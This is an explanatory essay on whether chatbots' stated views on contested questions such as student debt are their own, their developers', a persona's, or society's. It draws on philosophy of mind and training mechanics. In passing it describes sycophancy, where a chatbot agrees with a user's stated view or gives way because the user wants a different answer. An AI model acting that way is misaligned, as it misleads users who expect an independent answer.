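# Whether chatbot outputs express machine opinions or reflect the society behind their training data

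## How does a chatbot come to state a view, and how can that view be read?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are among the best known, and each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People use chatbots for facts, code and letters, and some also ask them what to think about politics and morals. If someone asks whether governments should cancel student debt, a chatbot might begin its reply with "I think they should not". That is phrased as an opinion, but the view could belong to the system itself, to the people whose writing the system learned from, to the company that trained it, to a character it plays, or to nobody.

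Student debt is a useful case to follow because no fact settles the question. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) include it among 220 contested questions they put to six language models. They argue that a model cannot be right or wrong on such questions, so what matters is whose judgment the user receives. Several parties influence the answer before the user reads it.

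### From training text to a reply

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from a very large collection of documents (books, web pages, code, archives) to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. On a subject such as student debt, the collection will contain opinion columns, forum arguments, campaign pages and economics papers. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit all of these documents as well as they can, without anyone entering a position on student debt.

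The result is a base model. It can continue a student union's leaflet or a fiscal conservative's column, and it favours either one only when the preceding text makes it more likely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that such prediction requires some model of the writer or speaker. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, the network has to capture how Obama argues. A base model makes a poor chatbot, though. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) explains that such a model may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text.

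Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example conversations in which an assistant answers a user's questions well. These conversations contain far less text than the pretraining data. In Šekrst's example, they have about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 6,700. Someone also chose to include each sentence in the conversations, whereas nobody can explain why a particular sentence is in a huge scrape of the web.

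Human annotators then compare two candidate answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Others generate the comparisons from written principles. If annotators prefer answers that lean against debt cancellation, or answers that decline to take a side, the model will shift that way whether or not the developer intended it.

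Companies sometimes deliberately shape how a chatbot handles opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training that rewards Claude for responses closer to a list of written traits. One trait, written in the first person, is to offer information and different perspectives on topics such as abortion rights and gun control without giving personal opinions. Post-training also gives the chatbot its default persona, a consistent set of traits, values and style that researchers call the Assistant.

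After training, the model reads a system prompt before it reads the user's message. This prompt is a set of instructions from the developer or from the business that deploys the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, asks Claude to be cautious with personal opinions on contested political topics. It adds that Claude "needn't deny having opinions" and can decline to share them, as a person might at work.

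A business that deploys a chatbot may want it to take a side. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). By default, an assistant asked whether it believes in affirmative action may reply that it has no opinion and offer to present several. If a business has instructed it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the approved reply starts with "No" and argues against the policy. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the Model Spec in August 2026, and another in October changed some of the defaults.

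The user's wording can also affect the view a chatbot states. "Should taxpayers pay off graduates' loans?" and "Should governments free a generation from debt?" ask about much the same policy, but they resemble different documents, so the model may continue them differently. A user who adds "I'm leaning towards cancellation" gives the model a further cue. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view "sycophancy".

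The model uses all this to compute a list of probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

### An example with invented numbers

In a simplified example with invented figures, the whole answer is one word, "yes" or "no". When the student-debt question is laid out as a conversation, a base model assigns a 55% probability to "yes" and 45% to "no". The 55% is the model's estimate of how this particular document would continue, and a different layout or opening line would change it. Even at this stage, then, the figure does not measure how common each opinion is in the training text.

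Post-training then shifts the split. In its textbook form, training with a reward model multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose "no" scores somewhat higher than "yes", and its factor is three times as large. The odds of "yes" to "no" then go from 55:45 to 55:135, or 29% "yes" and 71% "no".

Each user gets one draw. About three users in ten will read that governments should cancel the debt and about seven in ten that they should not. Both groups will also get reasons, and the reasons will fit, because the model predicts every later word from the words already in place. Two people who ask separately will get opposite answers 41% of the time, and neither will have any way of telling. (Many current chatbots write out some reasoning before they reply. The draw that decides the matter may then fall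 in text the user never sees.)

The operator can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and the chatbot answers "no" 71% of the time. At 0.5, it squares the odds, which raises the share to 86%. Close to zero, the chatbot almost always answers "no". A chatbot can therefore look firmly opposed to debt cancellation even though the model gives "no" a probability of only 71%.

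Suppose a cautious system prompt then leads the chatbot to lay out both sides without reaching a verdict in 90 replies out of 100. If the earlier 71–29 split holds among the other ten, about seven oppose cancelling student debt and three favour it. Most users would conclude that this chatbot has no view on the issue. A user who got it to answer in a single word might see the 71–29 split again.

### Opinion form, stance, position and responsibility

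"I think governments should not cancel student debt" has the grammatical form of an opinion, but an actor could say the same line without believing it. Pradhan and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a first-person argument, written as if by someone who sincerely holds the view. They collect three replies for each side of every question, so replies on both sides may well say "I". In an even clearer example from the Model Spec of October 2025, a user insists that the assistant pick a side, and OpenAI approves a reply that announces the flip of an imaginary coin and lands on "YES".

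A stance is the side that a text or model takes, measured without assuming that anyone believes it. Pradhan and colleagues have two other language models score each reply from −4, full support for one side, to +4, full support for the other, with instructions not to guess at any private belief behind it. To find a model's own side, they use a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick one of two stated positions, and draw six answers per question at temperature 1. Repeating the question helps, but six answers can still misidentify a weak lean. With the invented 71–29 split, six draws would give a majority for "no" about 76% of the time, a tie about 17% of the time, and a majority for "yes" about 6% of the time.

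To hold a position, a chatbot would need a state that lasts from one reply to the next and affects what it says, not just a run of similar outputs. Such a state might, for instance, tilt its advice to a graduate about whether to repay a loan early or wait for a government scheme. Whether this would count as a belief depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute. The literature is not always careful in its use of these terms. The subtitle of *Advising or Convincing?* refers to language models' "own opinions", but an appendix defines a model's position as its forced-choice behaviour, not a belief.

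Being responsible for a statement is different from holding the view it expresses. Someone is responsible for a statement if other people can demand reasons, a correction or compensation from them. A newspaper is responsible for an unsigned editorial even if half its staff reject it, and a person can hold a view privately without answering to anyone. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant pressed by a user to take a side should point out that its response does not necessarily reflect its developer's point of view. OpenAI disowns the opinion with that reminder, but someone may still be responsible for the statement.

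### Four readings

On the reflection reading, a chatbot's stated views reproduce attitudes and social relations present in its training text. The "no" on student debt would then combine the views of people who wrote about student debt, weighted by how much they wrote and how much of it the developer collected. The result would not be any particular person's view, and it might differ from the public's because people who publish on loan policy are an unrepresentative sample of the public.

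On the opinion reading, the view a chatbot states is its own. Supporters of this reading can accept that the system got its views from human text, since people also get most of their politics from others. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts at least the vocabulary of this reading when it suggests that what models believe may shape their words and actions as much as people's beliefs shape theirs.

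According to the developer reading, a chatbot's stated views come mainly from choices made by the company that trained it. The "no" is then a product decision, like the default settings on a phone, and need not be the sincere conviction of anyone at the company. The executives might all favour cancellation. The stronger form of this reading holds that the company meant to produce the view, and the weaker form holds only that its choices had this effect. What a company intends can differ widely from what its training produces. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the written rules, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

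The character reading assigns the view to a character that the model plays, normally the Assistant. In a novel, similarly, a line of dialogue belongs to the character, and the author may believe the opposite. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the Assistant in the same way, and hold that talk of beliefs and values makes sense for the Assistant even where it is doubtful for the network that produces it. The comparison with novels may fail for heavily trained systems. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) raises the possibility that, with enough post-training, a model stops simulating the Assistant as a separate character and comes to embody it. The character's view would then be hard to distinguish from the system's, and the character reading would turn into the opinion reading.

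More than one of these readings probably applies. Pretraining could supply the arguments against cancellation, ratings could determine which side the model favors, and the Assistant's professional manner could affect how much of that view reaches the user. The reflection and developer readings are mostly about where a view came from, while the opinion and character readings are about who or what holds it, so establishing one of the first pair would not by itself rule out either of the second.

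### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations on four points that researchers can check.

| | Reflection reading | Opinion reading | Developer reading | Character reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing the view to data** | The lean follows the balance of views in the pretraining text. | The source may lie anywhere; the view should fit with the system's other views. | The lean follows the example conversations, ratings and written rules. | The lean follows text about the kind of character the model plays. |
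| **Rewording the question** | Answers shift, because different wordings belong to different kinds of document. | The side stays the same unless the new wording adds a reason. | Answers hold steady where the company trained for steadiness, and may wander elsewhere. | Answers hold steady while the persona does, and change when the model takes another role. |
| **Post-training** | The base model's lean largely survives. | Any new view carries over to related questions and to advice. | The lean moves, and differs between companies that used similar web text. | Views move in bundles, as one would expect of a change in personality. |
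| **Unstated positions** | A lean in the probabilities, and nothing that works as a position. | A position that affects other replies even when no reply states it. | Silence where the company rewarded silence, whatever lies beneath. | A view that the Assistant keeps to itself and that another character need not share. |

Stable answers are limited evidence that a chatbot is expressing its own opinion. People expect a sincere opinion to survive a change of wording, but a company can train for stability, and a well-drawn character has it too. Instability is more informative. If a chatbot switches sides on student debt whenever "cancel" becomes "forgive", it is hard to credit the system with a settled view, though a person with no firm view might switch too.

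A large change after post-training would count against a pure reflection reading. It would not distinguish the developer reading from the character reading, because the company makes its choices and the Assistant takes shape during the same stage. The pattern of the change could distinguish them. If a company rewards a cautious tone in medical answers and the model's views on student debt also shift, though nobody wrote a rule requiring that, a change in character becomes the better explanation.

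Unstated positions need a different kind of evidence because the replies do not contain them. Forcing the model to choose a side can reveal a position, but it can also create one, just as a pollster who refuses to accept "don't know" gets answers even from people with no opinion. Researchers therefore also look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read information, such as the side the model would pick, from the model's internal activity. Steering means changing that activity along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. If steering along the same direction also reverses the advice on student debt, the information affects that advice, which comes closer to supporting the opinion reading. It would still be unclear whether the position belongs to the system or to the Assistant.

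Tracing where a view came from is the hardest test to run on the chatbots that most people use. Questioning a finished chatbot does not show which stage of training produced a view. Šekrst compares this to tasting ice cream, which does not reveal at which step the sugar was added. To identify the stage, researchers need the training text and saved copies of the model from each stage. The makers of some open research models publish both, but outsiders do not have them for the leading commercial models. Direct evidence about where views come from therefore tends to concern smaller and simpler systems than ChatGPT or Claude.

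## Can a system built from other people's words hold an opinion?

Suppose researchers managed to trace a chatbot's "no" on student debt all the way back, through the ratings and the example conversations, to columns and forum posts in its training text. Many people would conclude that the chatbot has no opinion of its own and only passes on other people's. The argument is older than language models, and it has roughly four steps:

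1. Everything a language model writes derives from text that people wrote.
2. All the model learned from that text is which words tend to follow which.
3. A system that recombines other people's words in this way means nothing by them.
4. If a system means nothing by "I think governments should not cancel student debt", it is not stating an opinion.

The last step is fairly sound. The other steps are weaker than they look, but the objections to them do not prove that chatbots have opinions.

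### Originality, parrots and missing intentions

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and does what people know how to order it to do. Turing (1950) quoted her and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not bothered to work out what followed from his own instructions. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

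Lovelace's remark fits a language model badly, since nobody has to order it to take a position on student debt. A critic can replace programmers with authors and argue that the model got whatever it has from the people who wrote its training text. But Turing's point about teaching then applies more strongly.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and has become the usual shorthand for the claim that a language model repeats patterns without understanding them. The argument, as the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reconstruct it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that training rewards the model only for predicting the next word, so nothing pushes it to represent the world. Defenders of the argument cite confident falsehoods and models that accept contradictory premises in different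 conversations.

Goldstein and Levinstein's best reply is that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict the next word. A model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better with some grasp of physics. They add that human thinking also relies heavily on statistical learning, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. Both points seem right, but they give only limited support to the view that chatbot outputs express machine opinions, because a model can represent how each camp argues about student debt without agreeing with either.

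Other critics start from the conditions words must meet to have meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's output has literal meaning only if the chatbot has certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, collects further arguments to the same effect. According to one, a word refers to a thing only if its user stands in the right causal or social relation to earlier uses, and chatbots do not. According to another, speech has meaning because speakers follow conventions, which requires that they could have done otherwise. Mallory also cites a version by the philosopher Bernard Williams that applies directly to opinions. Williams argues that to assert something sincerely, a speaker must be able to choose to say what they do not believe.

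A model could still represent things internally. As Mallory says, a parrot's brain can have representations even if its speech has no content.

### Libraries, photocopiers and borrowed meaning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a language model as a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library, that gives people access to what others have written. The comparison suits the reflection reading well, since nobody asks what a library thinks about student debt, even though it holds plenty of books that take a side. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this position "bibliotechnism". They begin by defending it against the obvious difficulty that language models, unlike libraries, constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before, and these still seem to mean something.

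Their defence rests on a distinction between basic and derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer used it that way. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic meaning, and by definition only the words of beings with beliefs, desires and intentions have it. The same word in a printed copy of the biography also refers to the poet, but derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the word on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

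Lederman and Mahowald then build their argument from n-gram models, simple language models that choose each word based only on the n − 1 words before it. When n is 1,000, such a model can do little except copy its training text, and its output has meaning in the way a photocopy does. When n is 1, the model draws single words at random from that text. Each word keeps its meaning because it is a copy of a word that someone used, but the string as a whole has none. If each word of a five-word sentence made up one in a thousand words of the training text (an invented figure), the model would produce that sentence about once in a quadrillion attempts. They count such a result as a fluke, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing.

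A slightly more complex machine takes a sentence, finds the names in it and swaps each for another name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Possibly nobody has ever had that thought. The sentence is false, but it means something because the name comes from one source, the rest of the sentence comes from another, and the machine reliably preserves the structure. Lederman and Mahowald give a rough test for this kind of dependence, which is whether the output would have a certain property if the system received text with that property, and would lack it if the system received text without it.

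Lederman and Mahowald propose that the property a large language model's output inherits from its training text is intelligibility. It cannot be grammar, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish. A wholly new paragraph can therefore inherit the meanings of its words and the intelligibility of its sources.

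If this is right, critics of the view that chatbots express opinions don't need a conclusion as strong as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. A chatbot can write an original, well-argued paragraph against cancelling student debt, and the paragraph can mean exactly what it appears to mean, without the chatbot holding that view. Fluency and originality are then poor evidence that a chatbot has an opinion.

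### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism but then raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name, so they could guess who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But plausibly nobody in the training text had ever called him that, in which case no causal chain connects the new name to an older use.

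The problem is sharper in a second task, where the model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and then describe the picture using those names. The things named did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald did not measure how reliably models can do this, but their argument depends on models being able to do it.

Anyone who wants to keep the library comparison has to find human intentions somewhere else. They might come from the people who rated answers in post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models could do the task well enough without such training. Perhaps the developers' intentions suffice, just as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including one that nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same network, one as a chatbot and the other to score the probability of sentences,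 and it would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred to anything. The user who typed the prompt also had intentions, but a random text generator could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate, though they worry that a reader would understand a sentence in the sand just as well.

These replies rely on intuitions about strange cases, and someone who does not share them can reject any of the four. The description around the name may also do more to determine whom it refers to than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Every phrase about the pamphlet and the execution has a borrowed meaning, and together the phrases single out Robespierre whatever name is used with them. But this does not explain the model's later behaviour. If it can go on answering questions about Marion Starlight correctly, the simplest explanation may be that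 it intends the name to stand for Robespierre.

Even so, intending to use a name in a certain way requires far less than having a view on public policy. Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions.

### Two theories of belief

Interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, explains its behaviour well. Roughly, a good explanation is simple and still accurate across a wide range of hypothetical cases. Lederman and Mahowald compare a falling apple with a person who buys coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground, because it is just as simple and predicts more. But a desire for coffee explains the purchase better than an account of the buyer's cells,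 which would be vastly more complicated and hardly more accurate.

This kind of theory defines beliefs and desires in relation to each other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a formula from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, as does *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true.

An interpretationist could test whether the chatbot believes that governments should not cancel student debt. If it does, and it wants to help its users reach sound conclusions, it should find weak points more readily in arguments for cancellation than in arguments against it, and its advice on related questions such as tuition fees should be consistent with that belief. If all of this happens, attributing the belief is useful. If only the direct answer leans towards "no", the 71% from the earlier invented example describes the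 behaviour just as well.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the general evidence suggestive but not decisive. They argue that mostly producing text doesn't rule out having beliefs and desires, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have them. They cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which an early version of ChatGPT offered its partner a better deal in a bargaining game after playing the partner's role. They also discuss coding agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long software tasks. These agents make a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails, and it is natural to describe one as believing that a certain file contains the error. *AI Wellbeing* reaches a stronger conclusion, that almost every theory of belief it covers allows such agents to have beliefs and desires.

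On the other hand, the user sets the agent's goals, and training, system prompt and instructions all shape its behaviour without a clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in wording can change what a chatbot says, which makes it hard to see the chatbot as pursuing anything. They sketch two replies. One is that each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the different answers, in which case the chatbot often says things it does not believe.

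Either reply might defend the claim that chatbots have beliefs in general, but neither shows that the chatbot has an opinion on student debt. If every session has its own agent, then in the invented example about 71 agents in 100 oppose cancellation and 29 support it, so the chatbot has no single opinion. If the chatbot only wants to please the user, its "no" is a tactic for doing so. Its answers can be read as an opinion only if it takes the same side across sessions, even when the user would prefer the other side.

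Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes something if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have put on representation. The state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

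Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. By probing the network's internal activity, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited that activity as though a piece had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Other researchers have since suggested that the network relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb, which makes the result less clear than it first seemed.

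With student debt, unlike the colour of a square, representing a position is different from holding it. Any model that can write for both camps must represent both positions, and to believe one of them it would have to treat that one differently. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that belief might require an internal mark that sorts claims into true and false and that the model uses to determine what to write. Researchers disagree about whether studies have found such a mark, and on a contested question it would have to work more like approval than like truth. Probe experiments on political positions bear on this more directly. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle, because a language model's inner workings can be inspected in a way that a person's cannot.

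### Quasi-beliefs, and what has them

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to postpone the dispute. He says a system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. One can then say that a chatbot quasi-believes its user lives in Canada, and predict that it will bring up Canadian loan rules, without deciding whether it really believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), a lecture whose abstract Bay Area Science published, Chalmers argues that language models are "at least" quasi-agents, leaving open whether they are more than that.

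Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects on similar grounds that interpretationism itself ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. This objection doesn't undermine the term "quasi-belief", which was never meant to settle what real belief is. But it does mean that someone who shows that a chatbot has a quasi-opinion on student debt has shown only a pattern in its behaviour.

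Chalmers claims that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the thread of memory that runs through a single conversation. Each step receives the text of the steps before it, and this connection makes them steps of one thing. He rejects the model as the holder because it is a set of numbers that serves a huge number of conversations at once, and the hardware because a company may process successive replies in one conversation on different machines. The forum post *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats a comparison he has used with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart for the customer even though it runs on several machines around the world.

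On this account, the two users who got opposite answers about student debt were talking to two different quasi-agents, and neither answer was the view of the model as a whole.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks such a thread is too weak a connection to make a single continuing mind. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment. Even with a full transcript of the earlier visits, the new doctor is not the same person as the old one. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model are functional duplicates, and that a second doctor with exactly the memories and dispositions of the first would presumably count as continuous with the first.

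That reply does not cover conversations in which the company switches between different models, so Keeling and Street also claim, more boldly, that the user and model simulate the character together, like two players in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, and that the character's mind exists in the exchange between them. The chatbot's opinion about student debt would then belong partly to the user, which is awkward if the user wanted an independent opinion.

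### Talking to a chatbot as make-believe

Mallory accepts the arguments that chatbot output is literally meaningless, and uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction to explain why people who read and use it are not simply confused. When children agree that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, an object whose real properties determine what the players should imagine. According to Mallory, a chatbot's text is likewise a prop in a game in which a fictional character has said something.

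The test case is ELIZA, an early program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote as a parody of a psychotherapist. It mostly repeated users' statements and asked how they felt. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory finds it more likely that she was playing along and wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters, just as a theatregoer can cry over a death on stage without believing it is real. If she had believed she was talking to a new intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

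People can learn things from such games. A pocket calculator does not know arithmetic, but its users treat the marks on the screen as answers, and they can rely on them because the marks correspond systematically to the results of the sums. In the student debt example, it is true within the game that the character opposes cancellation, but outside the game the chatbot has no view. Mallory adds that people can read a novel to learn about the beliefs and prejudices of its time, and can use a language model in similar ways. So fictionalism starts as a version of the character reading, but it can lead back to the reflection reading for a user who wants to learn something about the world.

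The theory does not cover every user, because it depends on what users have in mind. Mallory grants that a person who argues with a Twitter bot, believing it is human, is not pretending. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote and takes the answer seriously may not be pretending either.

*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* objects that fictional characters do not react to anyone. Tolkien's Frodo cannot answer a reader, whereas a chatbot takes up the user's words and ideas. Keeling and Street also distinguish chatbot characters from Frodo, and from the volleyball that the castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, because the model responds to the user. The difference is real, but a calculator also responds to what its user types, so responsiveness alone cannot be enough for a system to hold an opinion.

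### The argument from origin

All these positions can accept that a chatbot got its views from other people. The argument from origin is that the views therefore belong to society and not to the chatbot. That follows only if a view with a wholly social source cannot be one's own. But suppose a woman who grew up among fiscal conservatives and reads their newspapers opposes cancelling student debt, while her neighbour picked up the opposite view in a students' union. We would ordinarily say that both of them have an opinion.

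This reply shows less than it may seem to. A photocopied editorial also has a social source, but the photocopier has no opinion. Something other than the source must therefore separate the woman from the photocopier. She has reasons and experience, commits herself when she speaks, and can change her mind.

Her reasons affect her view. If she opposes cancellation because she expects higher taxes, and someone convinces her that taxes would not rise, she should waver. A chatbot also gives reasons, but in the earlier example the software drew the answer first and then produced reasons, which were equally fluent for either side. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current methods of post-training create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than genuine deliberation about norms. A natural reply is that people also often pick a side first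 and collect their reasons afterwards. Chatbots that write out some reasoning before they answer at least put the reasons first. For both people and chatbots, the useful test is whether the view changes when the reason is removed.

The woman may also have spent ten years repaying a loan, while the chatbot has only text about loans. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller generalized this point in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people who use it. When that person's friend describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus cannot make sense of the description, because it has never encountered anything on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that the case is so clear. They argue that things in the world cause the text about them, so a causal chain connects those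 things to the reader, and a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about the causes of the text, as scientists do about things too small to see.

People can have opinions on an issue without having experienced it or having a stake in it. Many who have never had student debt hold firm views about it. A chatbot is unaffected by what governments decide about student debt, but so is a pensioner in another country, who may still have an opinion.

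Commitment is harder to find in a chatbot. When the woman says what she thinks, her friends can remind her of it next week, and if she tells someone else the opposite, they may call her two-faced. A chatbot can tell one user "no" and the next "yes" without facing any consequences. One answer is that a user can hold the chatbot to what it said within a conversation, which is as long as Chalmers's virtual entity lasts. Another is that only stating an opinion involves commitment, since people hold views that they never tell anyone. Both answers seem right, but they imply that "I think" commits a chatbot to much less than it does a person.

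Revision over time is the hardest difference to explain away. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state no evidence could shift is not a belief, because a believer ought to change a belief in response to strong counter-evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. This seems to count against language models having beliefs, since their internal numbers stay fixed while people use them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to what it reads during a conversation. In a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-2's answers improved as it saw more examples, roughly as they would if it were updating on evidence as probability theory prescribes. The change does not carry over to other conversations, but people forget some of their beliefs too.

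The comparison with forgetting is too generous. A man who forgot each night every argument he had heard that day would still have opinions by the afternoon, and some might be well considered, but he would wake up with an opinion that no argument had ever influenced. A chatbot is in roughly this position on student debt, unless the product stores notes between conversations. A user may talk it out of its "no", or it may give way simply because the user obviously wants a "yes", but the next user gets the old "no" again.

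Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument might allow that a model has beliefs that are active in a conversation, but not lasting ones stored in the trained network. The stored leaning changes only when someone trains the model further. For a commercial chatbot, the developer usually does this training and also selects the new examples and ratings.

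## How closely do chatbot views follow society and the text it writes?

A chatbot first learns from a huge amount of people's writing, whatever its developer does later. On the reflection reading, its views come mostly from that writing and so reveal something about society, though they could reveal more than one thing.

A chatbot could reflect what people think, in which case its "no" on student debt would match the majority answer in a good survey. It could instead reflect what people write and developers collect, which leaves out the many people who never publish anything about loan policy. Or it could reflect relations of power and labour, such as who earns a living writing about loans, who rates chatbot answers for a low wage, and which groups hardly appear in the written record.

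The views expressed in a society's writing can differ from the views its members hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of adults favour cancelling student debt, but opponents write two thirds of the documents about it. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would oppose cancellation and misrepresent the public. A survey would reveal the mismatch and a count of documents would explain it, but neither would show why opponents write more, which might depend on which think tanks have money.

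### Markets, labour and ideology

The argument about social relations is mostly theoretical. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare language models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with libraries. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know and want into one number, losing nearly all the detail. An election result does something similar with opinions. Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model is a similarly incomplete but useful summary of text, and that its users can also rearrange what it summarises.

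In Farrell and colleagues' account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Someone who asks about student debt is dealing indirectly with columnists, forum posters and raters. Farrell and colleagues give little weight to the chatbot's appearance as a single speaker, because people have always found it easier to imagine large social systems, including markets and states, as persons.

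In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi write that language models create social relations between users and the people who wrote the training text. Researchers with access to both the model and the text can sometimes trace an output back to particular documents and their authors. Developers exercise power through what the model leaves out when it summarizes that text. A developer who trains a model to do well on average accepts worse performance in rare situations in return for better performance in common ones. Small groups, and people about whom little has been written, therefore get worse answers, perhaps with no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a borrower on an obscure loan scheme might get confident advice that applies to other borrowers but not to them.

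The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues more broadly that labour shapes the design of the machines as well as their data. In *The Eye of the Master*, he holds that algorithms have always imitated "the form of social relations and the organisation of labour". He gives the example of taxi drivers in an interview with Anderson (2024), *What is AI?*. The drivers' smartphones left traces of their journeys in data centres, and companies studied these traces to build a new kind of automation, apps that now organise the drivers' work. In the same interview, Pasquinelli traces neural networks back to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities that produced the IQ test, and objects that both reduce human culture to a few parameters chosen by people in power. In another interview, *Models of Hand and Head* (Pasquinelli and Caffoni), he says that with AI "mass culture has become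 statistical culture".

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature who directs a digital theory laboratory at New York University, calls ChatGPT an ideology machine. His 2023 essay in Jacobin, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*, opens with a message that an office at Vanderbilt University sent after a shooting at another university. The message urged people to come together as a community, and a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The office apologised after an outcry. Apart from ChatGPT's involvement, Weatherby found the message unremarkable, since it was boilerplate of a kind that offices had presumably been writing for years without help.

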